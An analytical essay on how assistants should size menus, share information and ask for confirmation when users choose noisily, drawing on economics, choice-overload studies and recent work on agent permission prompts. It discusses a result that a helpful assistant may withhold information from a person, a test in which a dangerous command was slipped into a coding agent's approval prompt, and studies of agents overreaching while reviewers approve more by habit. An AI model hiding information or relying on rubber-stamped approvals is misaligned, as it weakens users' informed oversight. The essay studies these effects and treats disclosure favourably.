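If the person has limited attention and an even default, the average payoff is still 0.73, but moving from an even chance to 73% takes 0.11 nats of information. At β = 1, each nat subtracts 1 from the payoff, which leaves a net value of 0.62. An even default suits someone who meets the options in a new order each time and so can't tell in advance which one to take.

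Someone who always finds the good option in the same place can take it by default, using no information and keeping the full value of 1. They never take the worthless option, so an assistant that sees a person choose the worthless option 27% of the time can rule this case out. The other three rows of the table predict the same choices.

The highest figure comes from random utility theory. Daniel McFadden, who turned the theory into a practical statistical method, explains in Access Magazine that choice probabilities can arise from a distribution of tastes. On this view, the random disturbances that produce softmax choices are real changes in what the person wants, though an observer can't see them. The values 1 and 0 are only averages, and the person prefers the "worthless" option on the days they take it. The menu is worth the average value of whichever option they prefer at the time, which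 is log(e¹ + e⁰) = 1.31. Of this, 0.73 comes from the options' average values and 0.58 from the person's taste on the day.

An assistant should therefore leave the new option out if the person slips or has to work out which option is which, and add it if their tastes change.

The slip and effort accounts can also imply opposite advice. If the assistant adds an option worth 0.7 to a menu with options worth 1 and 0, the average payoff falls from 0.731 to 0.720, because the new option draws some choices away from the best one. But under the effort account with an even default, the net value rises from 0.62 to 0.65. The person has less to lose by choosing carelessly, so they put in less effort, and they save more in effort than they lose in payoff.

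### Choice aversion

Fudenberg and Strzalecki (2015), in *Dynamic Logit with Choice Aversion*, combine several of these accounts in one formula. With β = 1, a menu of n options is worth

log Σ exp(U(a)) − κ · log n,

where κ measures how much the person dislikes larger menus. Setting κ to 0 gives the random utility figure of 1.31, and setting it to 1 gives the net value of 0.62 with an even default. Since κ has no effect on what the person takes from a given menu, an assistant can't learn it from a record of those choices. It would have to watch people choose between menus. In the example, anyone with κ above 0.45 would rather not have the worthless option.

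The same number appears in an example about magazine subscriptions. A reader can subscribe, or decide each week whether to buy the new issue. Leaving price aside, a subscriber receives some unwanted issues but has no more decisions to make. For a reader who would skip 27% of the issues, subscribing is better if κ is above 0.45.

With κ = 0, ten copies of an option worth 1 oddly have a combined value of 3.30, because the formula counts each copy as another chance of a pleasant surprise. With κ = 1, the extra copies add nothing. Fudenberg and Strzalecki say they would sometimes prefer a menu with one great option to a menu that also had several awful ones, because choosing takes effort and people make mistakes.

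Fudenberg and Strzalecki note that a person with κ = 1 may prefer a smaller menu because they worry about taking a bad option by accident or because they find it tiring to consider more options. Fudenberg and Strzalecki knew of no evidence on how common it is to prefer smaller menus. The preference alone does not show which reason applies.

### The value of fewer insurance plans

Brown and Jeon (2023), in *Endogenous Information and Simplifying Insurance Choice*, estimated how much effort matters in a real market. Older Americans buying prescription drug cover through Medicare, the public health insurance programme, can often choose from more than 35 plans. They can easily see each plan's premium, but estimating what they would pay for their own drugs takes research. Brown and Jeon fitted a model in which people choose how much of this research to do, then simulated removing the worst quarter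 of plans for people of each age.

The removal was worth $55 per person per year. About $12 came from better choices, and the other $43 came from people doing less research. Three models without a cost of information implied that the same change would harm people. In those models, choosing an expensive plan means that the person liked something about it, so removing the plan looks like a loss.

The gain from better choices also depends on whether people's unexplained tastes count as part of their welfare. Brown and Jeon follow the usual practice of counting them, which gives a gain of $12. Excluding them raises the gain to $44.

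Brown and Jeon estimated the value of the saved effort from the model, which assumes that the cost of information is proportional to its amount in nats, and did not measure effort directly. They put the average cost of research at $127 a year and consider this reasonable, partly because people in an earlier survey spent an average of about three hours considering plans.

### Why a helpful assistant might hide the manual

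The same question arises when an assistant decides how much to tell someone. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) asked in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* whether an assistant that shares a person's goals would ever have reason to withhold information from them. They define observation interference as taking an action that leaves the person less informed than another action with otherwise the same effects would have.

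If the person chooses optimally and the assistant knows nothing the person doesn't, the two can always do as well as possible without interference. This may not be true if the person is Boltzmann-rational. In the main example, someone has to run a computer command with one of two flags, which are optional settings. The worse flag is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The assistant can show the person either the full manual page, which gives the exact values, or a short summary, which only identifies the better flag. A person who reads the summary expects the better flag to be worth 4.

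With β = 1, someone who reads the summary picks the wrong flag 1.8% of the time. Someone who reads the manual picks the wrong flag only 0.1% of the time when the better one is worth 7, but 27% of the time when it is worth 1. The average payoffs are

summary: 4 × 0.982 = 3.93

manual: ½ × 7 × 0.999 + ½ × 1 × 0.731 = 3.86.

An assistant that maximises payoff will therefore show the summary. The person is not deceived, since they know the better flag could be worth 1 or 7.

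Proposition 6.3 extends the result to every β above zero. For each β, there is a situation in which the assistant has to interfere to get the best outcome, even though neither side has private information. The proof rescales the flags' values for each β.

The interference in this proposition is a real loss of information. Knowing that the assistant always shows the summary does not help the person work out how much the better flag is worth. In another of the paper's examples, by contrast, an assistant hides the incompatible versions of some software from a list, and a person who knows this can tell from the shortened list which versions will work.

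The proposition still allows the manual to be better than the summary for some β when the flags' values are fixed. With values of 1 and 7, the manual gives the higher payoff if β is below about 0.77. Emmons and colleagues prove that extra information never lowers the average payoff when β is small enough. The person is then choosing almost at random, and their small gain over chance depends on the difference in value between the options. The manual increases that difference on average. When β is large, almost all the remaining errors occur when the options are close in value. The manual creates such a case by revealing that the better flag is worth only 1. For large β, the general result in favour of hiding information applies only if that information would never change which option is best.

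Emmons and colleagues simulated a person choosing among five products with an assistant, where each knew something the other didn't. Each product's value was the sum of two random numbers between 0 and 1. The person saw the first number for every product and followed the softmax rule on those numbers. The assistant saw the second number for only two products. It could hide products so that the person never chose them, and it hid those with the lowest second number, using the expected value for numbers it couldn't see. The simulation ran 30,000 trials for each setting, with β between 0.01 and 100.

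At β = 0.01, the assistant did best by hiding four products, which meant choosing for the person. As β rose, hiding products wasted more of what the person knew. One can calculate the average payoffs exactly at the extremes of β. A person who chooses at random gets 1.00 with nothing hidden and 1.21 with four products hidden. A person who always takes the product that looks best gets 1.33 with nothing hidden, 1.35 with one hidden and 1.21 with four hidden.

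### The manual when effort counts

Emmons and colleagues measure only payoffs. The net values in the next table are new and come from applying the capacity-limited model to their flag example. The calculation assumes a fixed default that gives the two flags equal probability and a penalty of 1/β per nat.

| β | Payoff: summary | Payoff: manual | Net value: summary | Net value: manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
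| 0.5 | 3.52 | 3.71 | 2.87 | 3.12 |
| 1 | 3.93 | 3.86 | 3.33 | 3.46 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 3.98 | 3.77 | 3.78 |

At β = 1, counting effort reverses the advice. Someone who reads the summary must be careful every time, because the flag might be worth 7, and this takes 0.60 nats. Someone who reads the manual can relax when only 1 is at stake, and uses 0.40 nats on average. Compared with the summary reader, the manual reader loses 0.07 in payoff but saves 0.20 in effort.

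The manual has the higher net value at every β, and this follows from a general property of the formula. With a fixed default p₀, the net value of options with expected values u is

V(u) = (1/β) · log Σ p₀(a)·exp(β·u(a)).

This log-sum-exp function is the highest value of Σ p(a)·u(a) − (1/β)·D(p‖p₀) that any policy p can achieve. For any one policy, the expression is a straight-line function of u, because the information cost doesn't depend on u. The maximum of straight-line functions is convex, so the log-sum-exp function's average over several points is never less than its value at the average point.

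Now suppose that a person who has read the summary could also read the manual. The manual would show them one of several messages s, with probabilities p(s), and change their expected values from u₀ to uₛ. The expected values after reading must average out to those before reading, so Σ p(s)·uₛ = u₀. Convexity then gives

Σ p(s)·V(uₛ) ≥ V(u₀).

More information therefore never lowers net value. Someone with the manual can always choose as if they had read only the summary, with the same average payoff and the same effort, so if they choose differently, their net value must be at least as high. If the default gives every option some probability, information raises net value whenever it changes the differences in value between options.

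The result holds for every fixed default, not only an even one, so it also holds if the person adopts the best default for each page. It applies to random utility too, because with two options at β = 1 the random utility value is always 0.69 higher than the net value with an even default. Under random utility, the manual is worth 4.16 and the summary 4.02.

Counting effort makes little difference when β is very low or very high. A person with a very low β chooses almost at random and so uses hardly any information, while for a person with a very high β each nat of information takes almost no effort. In a choice between options worth 1 and 0, the deduction for effort is largest, at about 0.17, when β is near 2.6.

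### Limits of the argument

An assistant that counts only payoffs will show the summary at β = 1 under both readings, because both predict the same choices. Goal-attainment power also leaves out effort, and it doesn't include the size of the stakes. If the person's possible goals are to run the command with flag 1 or with flag 2, whichever is better, they succeed 98% of the time with the summary and 87% with the manual. With ζ = 2, this gives them 0.95 bits of power with the summary and 0.58 bits with the manual. An assistant that maximises this measure would show the summary at every β, even where the manual gives the higher payoff.

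The case for the manual also has a weakness. The net-value formula counts only the effort of processing information that affects the choice, so it treats finding the better flag in a long document as no harder than finding it in a short one. If the extra reading lowers the person's net value by more than 0.14 at β = 1, the summary is better even when effort counts. Emmons and colleagues say that people are more likely to misread the manual because it is more complicated, but their calculation also leaves out its length, and the extra errors in their model come entirely from the smaller difference between the flags.

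The case for the summary relies on β staying the same, which means the person trades information against payoff at a fixed rate. Suppose instead that they can use at most 0.60 nats of information per choice, the amount they use with the summary at β = 1. They then pick the better flag 98% of the time whether it is worth 1 or 7, and the average payoff is 3.93 with either page. If they can also save attention on some choices and use it on others, the manual gives 3.98. In either case, an assistant that counts only payoffs would have no reason to hide the manual.

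Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020), in *Attention Management*, model an adviser who cares only about the quality of a person's decisions, while the person also cares about the effort of processing information. They prove that full information is guaranteed to be best for the decisions only if there is a single issue to learn about. With several issues, the adviser may do better by withholding some information so that the person pays attention to the rest. In the flag example, the two issues are which flag is better and how much the choice matters. Hiding how much the choice matters keeps the person careful even when little is at stake.

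*Optimal Attention Management* (2020), by the same economists, gives the example of a teacher who wants a student to do well in an exam. Each answer is true, false or uncertain, and the score depends on how close the student comes to the right one. Depending on how much effort attention takes, the student can score higher if the teacher presents some of the true or false answers as uncertain. But the student could have ignored any part of the full information, so withholding some of it can't make them better off once their effort is counted. A teacher may reasonably put the exam result first, but an assistant that helps with everyday choices has less reason to ignore the person's effort, unless their mistakes are dangerous or affect other people.

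Emmons and colleagues suggest that future assistants could say when they are withholding information and let people override this. In the flag example, a summary with a link to the manual would do both. The person could then decide whether knowing the stakes was worth the extra reading, and the assistant would not have to estimate how much effort the reading takes.

Some kinds of help depend less on why people make errors. Handel and Schwartzstein (2018) argue in *Frictions or Mental Gaps* that knowing why consumers fail to use available information is essential for predicting the effect of a policy that targets one particular obstacle, such as the effort of searching. It matters less for a policy that steers people strongly towards better options. If the assistant could read the manual and set the better flag itself, the person would receive the full average payoff of 4 without any effort,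 whatever the reason for their mistakes. The assistant can't do this on the button panel, because it doesn't know what the person wants.

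## How many options the assistant should leave open

On the button panel, the assistant's main decision is how many buttons to leave. In Proposition 7, Heitzig and Potham work out the best number for a person who follows the softmax rule. A person who faces an information price should get the same number, but a person with an information budget may be better off with far more.

### The best menu for a softmax user

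With k buttons, a person who wants one of the k goals on the panel attains it with probability

C = e^β / (e^β + k − 1).

These k goals all have the same C, and goals without a button add nothing, so goal-attainment power is

I = log₂(k · C^ζ) = log₂ k + ζ log₂ e^β − ζ log₂(e^β + k − 1).

An extra button raises the first term, because it brings one more goal within reach, and lowers the total through the last term, because it is one more button to press by mistake. In natural logarithms, the first effect is 1/k per button and the second is ζ/(e^β + k − 1). They balance when e^β + k − 1 = ζk, which gives

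k = (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1).

On smaller panels the gain is larger than the loss, and on larger panels it is smaller, so power peaks at this number.

With ζ = 2, the best menu has 2 buttons if β = 1, 19 if β = 3 and 147 if β = 5. Unless β is small, the person's chance of success on the best menu is close to 1 − 1/ζ. An assistant with ζ = 2 therefore keeps adding buttons until the person is wrong almost half the time, which is a high error rate for a measure meant to favour reliability.

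Heitzig and Potham say only that the assistant will "likely" choose this number. The assistant picks actions by a softmax over power, as a precaution against optimizing an imperfect measure too strongly. They had already stated the result in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025).

With ζ = 2, offering half or twice the best number of buttons lowers power by only 0.17 bits. Errors in β matter much more, because the best number grows exponentially with β. If the assistant assumes that β is 3 when β is really 1, it offers 19 buttons instead of 2. The person then succeeds 13% of the time and has −1.6 bits of power instead of 0.1.

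### What the trimming depends on

The rest of this section uses the example of a person with e^β = 12 (β of about 2.5), who presses the right button 80% of the time on a four-button panel. With ζ = 2, they have the most power, 1.71 bits, on a panel with 11 buttons, where they press the right one 55% of the time.

Suppose this person has 64 possible goals and is equally likely to want any of them. With all 64 buttons, they press the right one on 16% of days. If the assistant trims the panel to 11 buttons, they get what they want on only 9% of days, because their goal has a button on only 11 days in 64.

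The smaller panel still scores higher because squaring the probabilities gives more weight to a few fairly reliable goals than to many unreliable ones. How many options the assistant trims therefore depends on the designer's choice of ζ. The best panel has 22 buttons with ζ = 1.5 and 5 or 6 with ζ = 3. With ζ = 1, each new button would add to the sum, so there would be no best number.

The result also depends on each new button making mistakes more likely. That is plausible if the person confuses the labels, but less so if their finger sometimes lands on a neighbouring button, because a button has only a few neighbours however large the panel is. Heitzig and Potham use a fixed error rate when they study confirmation requests. If this person were wrong 20% of the time on every panel, each extra button would increase their power, to 5.4 bits with 64 buttons, so an assistant that modelled errors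 this way would never remove any.

Persistent errors can also remove the reason to trim. Suppose the person always presses the same button for a given goal, having first chosen it by the softmax rule. An assistant that has never observed the person will calculate the same C as before and trim to 11 buttons. An assistant that knows the person's habits knows which goals they always attain and which they never attain, so C is 1 or 0 for each goal and ζ has no effect. Power is then the logarithm of the number of goals the person handles correctly. On average that number is 6 with 11 buttons and 10.2 with 64, so the larger panel is better.

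### The same menu with an information price

Now suppose the person makes mistakes because each nat of information reduces their payoff by 1/β. If the goals are equally likely, the best default is uniform and the ordinary softmax rule holds. C is then the same as before for every k, so the best menu is also the same.

Calling the errors deliberate makes no difference here, because goal-attainment power doesn't count effort. The assistant trims to 11 buttons either way.

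The two models give different results when some goals are rare. If someone who economises on information never presses the buttons for those goals, removing the buttons achieves nothing.

### The menu with an information budget

With a fixed budget, the person uses the same amount of information on every panel and β adjusts. Heitzig and Potham do not cover this case. The following new calculation combines their measure with a standard formula from rate–distortion theory, the part of information theory on how accurate a message can be when the channel carries limited information.

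Let D be the person's error rate. Before a press, an observer who knows only that the k goals are equally likely has log₂ k bits of uncertainty about the goal. After seeing the press, the observer still doesn't know whether it was right. This uncertainty is h(D) = −D log₂ D − (1 − D) log₂(1 − D). If the press was wrong, which happens with probability D, the goal could be any of the other k − 1, which leaves another log₂(k − 1) bits. The information that the press carries about the goal is the difference:

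R = log₂ k − h(D) − D log₂(k − 1).

By Fano's inequality, an error rate of D requires at least this much information, so the formula also gives the lowest error rate possible with a budget of R.

To compare the models fairly, we give both people an 80% chance of success with four buttons. With k = 4 and D = 0.2, the formula gives R = 2 − 0.72 − 0.32 = 0.96 bits. We then hold R at 0.96 bits and solve the formula numerically for D for each of the other panels. Power with ζ = 2 is log₂(k · (1 − D)²).

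| Buttons | Price: success | Price: bits used | Price: power | Budget: success | Budget: power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92% | 0.61 | 0.77 | 99.6% | 0.99 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.96 | 1.36 | 80% | 1.36 |
| 11 | 55% | 0.96 | 1.71 | 55% | 1.72 |
| 32 | 28% | 0.57 | 1.32 | 38% | 2.19 |
| 64 | 16% | 0.34 | 0.71 | 31% | 2.58 |
| 121 | 9% | 0.20 | 0.00 | 26% | 2.99 |

The two people are nearly identical at 11 buttons, because the one who loses payoff for each bit used also uses about 0.96 bits there. With 64 buttons, finding the right one every time would take 6 bits and subtract 1.67 from that person's payoff of 1, so they use only 0.34 bits and mostly guess. With 121 buttons, they have no more power than with a single button. The person with a budget keeps using 0.96 bits on larger panels.

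An assistant that assumes a price will therefore cut the panel to 11 buttons, while one that assumes a budget will keep adding buttons. The two assumptions give the same predictions at 4 and at 11 buttons, so data from small panels would not show which is wrong. Under the budget, β rises from 2.5 with 4 buttons to 3.3 with 64, so an assistant that measured β on the small panel and held it constant would underestimate the person's accuracy on the large one by half.

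Under a budget, power eventually grows without limit as k increases, for any ζ, because the number of goals rises in proportion to k while the chance of success falls only roughly in inverse proportion to log k. Power can fall before it rises, though. With ζ = 3, a panel of three buttons gives more power than any larger panel with fewer than about 135. An assistant that added one button at a time could therefore stop at three, because a fourth would reduce power.

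### An average budget and a hard limit

R is an average, so the person can use more information on some presses than on others. Suppose they have an average of 1 bit per press and a panel of 64 buttons. They could use 6 bits on one press in six, which is enough to find the right button for certain, and guess on the other five. This scheme succeeds 18% of the time. The formula gives 31% for 1 bit, which is the best any scheme can do.

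If the limit applies to each press separately, the person does much worse. Someone with exactly 1 bit per press can tell only two cases apart, so they can respond correctly to at most two of the k goals. They succeed at most 50% of the time with four buttons and 3% with 64. If the two goals are always the same, they have 1 bit of power however many buttons there are. If the two goals vary at random from day to day, their power is log₂(4/k), which falls from 1 bit with two buttons to −4 bits with 64.

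Even if a person's capacity seems fixed, the assistant should not add buttons until it knows whether they can save attention on one press and use it on another.

### Evidence on large menus

Psychologists and marketing researchers have studied a related problem, choice overload, for decades. Interest revived in 2000, when Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper set up a tasting table in an upscale grocery store with either 6 or 24 jams. More shoppers approached the larger display, but 3% of those who saw it bought a jam with the coupon they were given, compared with 30% for the smaller one. In another study they ran, people rated their choice 5.5 out of 7 when they chose from 30 chocolates and 6.3 when they chose from 6.

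Later results were mixed. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd's *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (2010) combined 63 comparisons from 50 experiments with 5,036 participants. The small menus averaged 7 options and the large ones 34. The mean effect was 0.02 standard deviations in the direction of overload, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.12. Attempts to repeat the jam study in a German supermarket and the chocolate study in a laboratory found no harm from the larger menus. Published studies were somewhat more likely to report overload than unpublished ones.

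The individual results still varied more than chance would explain. *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload* (Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman, 2015) analysed 99 observations covering 7,202 people and identified four factors that make overload more likely: a complex set of options, a difficult task, uncertain preferences, and a wish to minimise effort. The overall effect was significant once these factors were taken into account. The two meta-analyses conflict less than they seem to, because an average near zero can combine harm in some conditions with benefits in others.

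Misuraca, Nixon and colleagues (2024) write that researchers have replicated choice overload with many products, activities and populations. But several of the studies they list, including those on pens and coffee, were already in the 2010 meta-analysis, so they are not new evidence against its result.

These experiments mostly measured whether people chose anything, how satisfied they were, and whether they regretted or wanted to change their choice. They did not measure how often people found an option they had already decided on, the outcome predicted in the table above. Researchers often picked unfamiliar products so that participants would have no prior preference. We therefore can't tell from these studies whether success falls as the price model or the budget model predicts.

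The panel's user most resembles the participants who knew what they wanted. Scheibehenne and colleagues found that people with expertise or clear prior preferences did better with more options. This fits both models, because a larger menu is more likely to include what such a person wants. In the example with 64 goals, even the person with an information price succeeded more often on the full panel.

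Other findings suggest that the amount of information matters as well as the number of options. In one experiment that Scheibehenne and colleagues review, a larger choice of pencils lowered satisfaction when the descriptions covered six attributes but not when they covered one. In another, more chocolates lowered satisfaction only when participants felt rushed, though each condition had just 21 people. Both results fit a limit on processing better than random errors in carrying out a choice. They don't show whether people can process only a fixed amount of information or whether each bit takes effort, since a deadline could reduce the total available or make each bit harder to get.

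Scheibehenne and colleagues also tested whether more options help at first and then do harm. Across all 63 comparisons, a quadratic curve in the size of the larger menu explained only 2% of the variation. This is weak evidence against Proposition 7, because the peak depends on β. With ζ = 2, the peak moves from 6 options at β = 2 to 54 at β = 4, so pooling tasks of different difficulty could hide a peak in each.

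A much larger field experiment did find a peak, with shoppers most likely to buy when shown just two products. *The Choice Overload Effect in Online Recommender Systems* (Long, Sun and colleagues, 2024) covers 1.6 million consumers on an online retail platform. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *As Few as Three Options Can Be Too Many for Online Shoppers*, the platform was Alibaba, and the shoppers had asked a seller about a product without buying it. They then received a message showing that product alone or with one, two or three similar ones.

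About two thirds of the fall beyond two products came from people who never began a new search. Neither capacity model readily explains this. In the table, the person with an information price uses more information with four buttons than with two, and a shopper who sees a third product can ignore it. The fall was also larger for expensive items, although someone who weighs effort against the stakes should look more carefully at those. Expensive products may also be harder to compare, however. The researchers suggest that people anticipate regretting the wrong choice, which would make them averse to larger menus even if they would choose well from them.

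### Sorting, grouping and hiding

Removing options is only one way to make a large menu easier to use. Scheibehenne and colleagues report that when shops reduced their range, sales sometimes rose but in many cases fell or stayed the same. They also describe an experiment in which more options lowered satisfaction only when the options weren't sorted into categories. They caution that a lack of categories can't fully explain choice overload, because most studies that found no overload didn't use categories either.

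Whether grouping helps on the panel depends on the human model. Suppose the assistant arranges all 64 goals in three steps, with four buttons at each step. If the person slips independently at each step and presses the right button 80% of the time, they reach their goal with probability 0.8³, or 51%. Their power is 4.1 bits, compared with 1.7 bits on the trimmed panel. (These figures and those below are new calculations with ζ = 2.) The extra steps take time, which reduces power under Heitzig and Potham's full measure, but only by 0.06 bits with a discount factor of 0.99 per step.

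When each bit of information takes effort to use, the same grouping does not help by itself. The person knows that later steps will take more effort and may still go wrong, so the right group is worth less to them at the first step than the goal itself, and they look less closely. Their chances of pressing correctly at the three steps are 36%, 56% and 80%, which multiply to 16%, exactly as on the flat panel. Picking one goal out of 64 takes the same amount of information whether the person uses it all at once or in stages.

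Grouping can still help this person if it makes the information easier to process, for example by using categories they already know. If clear headings halved the effort per bit, β would double and success on the full panel would rise from 16% to 70%. An assistant should break a long menu into steps if it attributes mistakes to random slips, but should first improve the labels and categories if it attributes them to the effort of processing information.

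For a person with a budget, the success rate depends on whether the budget covers each press or the whole task. With 0.96 bits per press, they succeed 51% of the time in three steps. If the 0.96 bits must cover the whole task, they succeed 31% of the time, the same as on a flat panel with 64 buttons.

The assistant could also show some options immediately and put the rest behind a "More" button. Suppose the first screen has buttons for ten goals and a second screen has buttons for the other 54. If the person slips independently at each press, they attain each of the first ten goals 55% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Their power is 1.82 bits, slightly above the 1.71 bits of the trimmed panel, and they can still attain every goal. The advantage disappears for someone with an information price who wants all 64 goals equally often, because they again succeed on only 16% of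 days.

People want some things much more often than others, which strengthens the case for hiding rare options instead of removing them. They can then reach the common options with little attention and still find the rest when it matters. The order should stay stable, however, because moving buttons between screens to match recent use would disrupt people's habits.

Heitzig and Potham suggest another approach for an assistant that can carry out whole plans. The assistant gives each button a plan that serves several goals, so that a small panel covers as many goals as possible. The method starts with one random goal per button, finds the best plan for each button's goals, moves every goal to the button whose plan serves it best, and repeats the last two steps. They describe this for a person who never makes mistakes, but it would help a softmax user too. If each of the 11 buttons fully served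 two goals instead of one, the panel would serve twice as many goals without adding any wrong buttons, and power would rise from 1.7 to 2.7 bits.

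## Confirmation requests, single removals and off switches

An assistant can ask the person to confirm their choice instead of removing options from the menu. Whether this helps depends on whether the person would repeat a mistake when asked. Under Boltzmann rationality, each answer is an independent random draw, so the person may correct a mistake when asked again. Someone with limited capacity may also correct it, provided they pay attention to the question. Under the Boltzmann policy distribution, the person may confirm a wrong choice out of the same habit that led them to make it.

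### How many times to ask

In Proposition 8, Heitzig and Potham work out the best number of confirmation requests. A person wants an assistant to do either A or B. The assistant commits in advance to k, the number of times the person must state their choice (one order and k − 1 confirmations). The person gives the wrong order with probability ε and independently answers each confirmation request wrongly with the same probability. If they confirm every time, the assistant obeys. Otherwise they start again with a new order.

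A round ends with the right action with probability (1 − ε)^k and with the wrong one with probability ε^k. Each round takes k steps, and each step multiplies the value of success by a discount factor γ. Adding up all the rounds in which the person could succeed gives

C = γ^k (1 − ε)^k / (1 − γ^k (1 − (1 − ε)^k − ε^k)).

The table uses ε = 10% and γ = 0.99. Its last column is a new calculation for a different population, in which 90% of people never err and 10% always give and confirm the wrong order.

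| Confirmations | Round ends correctly | Round ends wrongly | Person starts again | C, independent errors | C, persistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.891 | 0.891 |
| 1 | 0.810 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.964 | 0.882 |
| 2 | 0.729 | 0.001 | 0.270 | 0.958 | 0.873 |

With independent errors, one confirmation is best. It cuts the chance that the assistant eventually does the wrong thing from 10% to 1.2%. A second would cut it to 0.14%, but the exchange would take 4.1 steps on average instead of 2.4. (In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham said that the assistant would ask twice at this error rate and discount factor, but the formula above gives one request.)

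With the discount factor held fixed, the best number of confirmations rises and then falls as a person becomes less reliable. It is zero at an error rate of 1%, one at 10% and two at 20%. At 50% it is zero again, because a correct order is then as likely to fail the check as a wrong one.

The assistant in this example cares only about the person's power at the start of the exchange. If it also cared about the person's later power, it would have a second reason to ask for confirmation before an irreversible action, since the person keeps both options until the assistant acts. Heitzig and Potham expect the assistant to obey eventually, because otherwise the person could not attain either goal.

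When errors are persistent, asking for confirmation adds delay without preventing any of them, so it is best not to ask. First orders look the same in both populations, with one in ten wrong, so an assistant can't tell which of the two columns applies until it has seen how people respond to being asked to confirm.

Most people probably fall in between. Suppose a person confirms 90% of their correct orders, and each new order is again right 90% of the time. Asking for one confirmation is then better than asking for none as long as the person approves fewer than 79% of their wrong orders. If their errors were independent, they would approve 10% of their wrong orders.

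### Removing the option a person misuses

Persistence also changes what power a given success rate provides. If a person attains each of two goals 80% of the time, their goal-attainment power with ζ = 2 is log₂(2 × 0.8²) = 0.36 bits. Now suppose that they always attain or never attain each goal, with an 80% chance of the former. The expected sum is 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, and its logarithm is 0.68 bits. (Averaging the logarithm itself would not work, because the person has a 4% chance of attaining neither goal, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.)

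A person with fixed habits always misses the same goal, so an assistant should look for the option they misuse instead of shortening the whole menu.

For example, a panel has buttons for the kettle, the blinds, a neighbour and the radio, plus a reset button that serves none of the person's goals. Someone who always presses reset when they want the radio attains three of their four goals and has 1.58 bits of power. If removing the reset button leads them to find the radio button, their power rises to 2 bits. For someone who slips at random with β = 3, removing it raises power only from 1.48 to 1.60 bits. Removing any other useless button would help this second person exactly as much, but the person with the habit gains only if the assistant removes the button they press by mistake.

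Removing a misused button works less well when the button is also useful. If the person presses the blinds button when they want the kettle, removing it may let them use the kettle, but they can no longer use the blinds, so they still attain only three of their four goals. Moving or relabelling the button could let them attain all four.

To do any of this, the assistant has to know that the presses are mistakes and not a sign of what the person wants.

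### Prompts that compete for attention

A person with limited capacity may not examine a confirmation request closely enough to answer it well. Suppose they approve or refuse each request. The right answer is worth 1, the wrong one is worth 0, and each nat of information subtracts 1/3 from the payoff. With the best default, the share of bad requests they catch depends on how common bad requests are. These figures are new calculations.

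| Requests that the person should refuse | Caught with random error, β = 3 | Caught with limited capacity, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 95% | 80% |
| 10% | 95% | 55% |
| 5% | 95% | 5% |
| Under 4.7% | 95% | 0 |

Checking would leave this person with an error rate of 4.7%. When fewer than 4.7% of requests are bad, they do better by approving everything, which also takes no effort. An assistant that asks about many harmless actions can therefore stop the person from checking the dangerous ones. Higher stakes have the opposite effect. If approving a bad request loses 2 instead of 1, the person keeps checking until fewer than 0.24% of requests are bad.

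Researchers have long known that people pay less attention to warnings they see repeatedly, a process called habituation. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites this research in discussing AI coding agents, which often ask permission before running a command or changing a file. The largest recent test is in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor paid 1,053 testers to work with the company's coding agent and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

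Random error alone can't explain these figures, because a softmax chooser picks the better of two options at least half the time. If refusing was the better option for the testers, they must have leaned towards approval, through habit or an uneven default. They may also have cared little, since they were not working on their own code. Anthropic published the figures to support replacing most prompts with an automated check.

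In ordinary use, the company's customers approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. This difference fits the capacity-limited model, since people have more reason to read requests that often need changing. It doesn't prove the model, because if more of the plans were bad, people would reject more plans than prompts however much attention they paid.

These rates would make a confirmation nearly useless in the example from Proposition 8. Suppose a person confirms 97% of their correct orders and, like the testers, 86.4% of the wrong ones. With one confirmation C is 0.891, the same as with none. At the early-session rate it would be 0.894, and at the late-session rate 0.883. This calculation is only a rough guide, because it combines two groups of people and assumes they would treat their own orders as they treat an agent's commands.

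Surveys suggest that people are selective about what they check carefully. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more for *Let the Agent Do It?*. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time and 20.6% approved by default, but 76.6% checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* reports that experienced users of Claude Code turn on automatic approval more often and also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to have shifted some of their attention from the approval prompts to the agent's work.

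Fewer prompts do not guarantee better answers, though. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action. Another first set standing rules ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. The second group saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but its block rate for overreaching actions was 20 percentage points lower. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead. The two designs differed in several ways, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of fewer prompts, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that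 people simply divide a fixed amount of attention among the prompts they see.

Rising approval can also be reasonable. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes submitted by AI agents. Approval rose from 30.1% in each reviewer's earlier reviews to 36.8% in their later ones, and comments on specific lines fell by 22% between their first and last tenth of reviews. Approval of changes written by humans in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not become lenient in general. Yu and colleagues favour habituation under a growing workload as the explanation, partly because the reviewers whose approval rose most also cut their comments most. But they did not measure code quality directly, and if the agents improved, reviewers with limited capacity would have been right to look less closely.

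The wording of a request affects how much effort it takes to check. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents' handling of files. In 80 of them users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave users too little information to decide. A prompt typically shows a command instead of its effect on the files, and even a short command can run a long hidden script. Stating the effect would make the request easier to check, which would help a person with limited capacity more than a second request would. It would help less if the person approves without reading.

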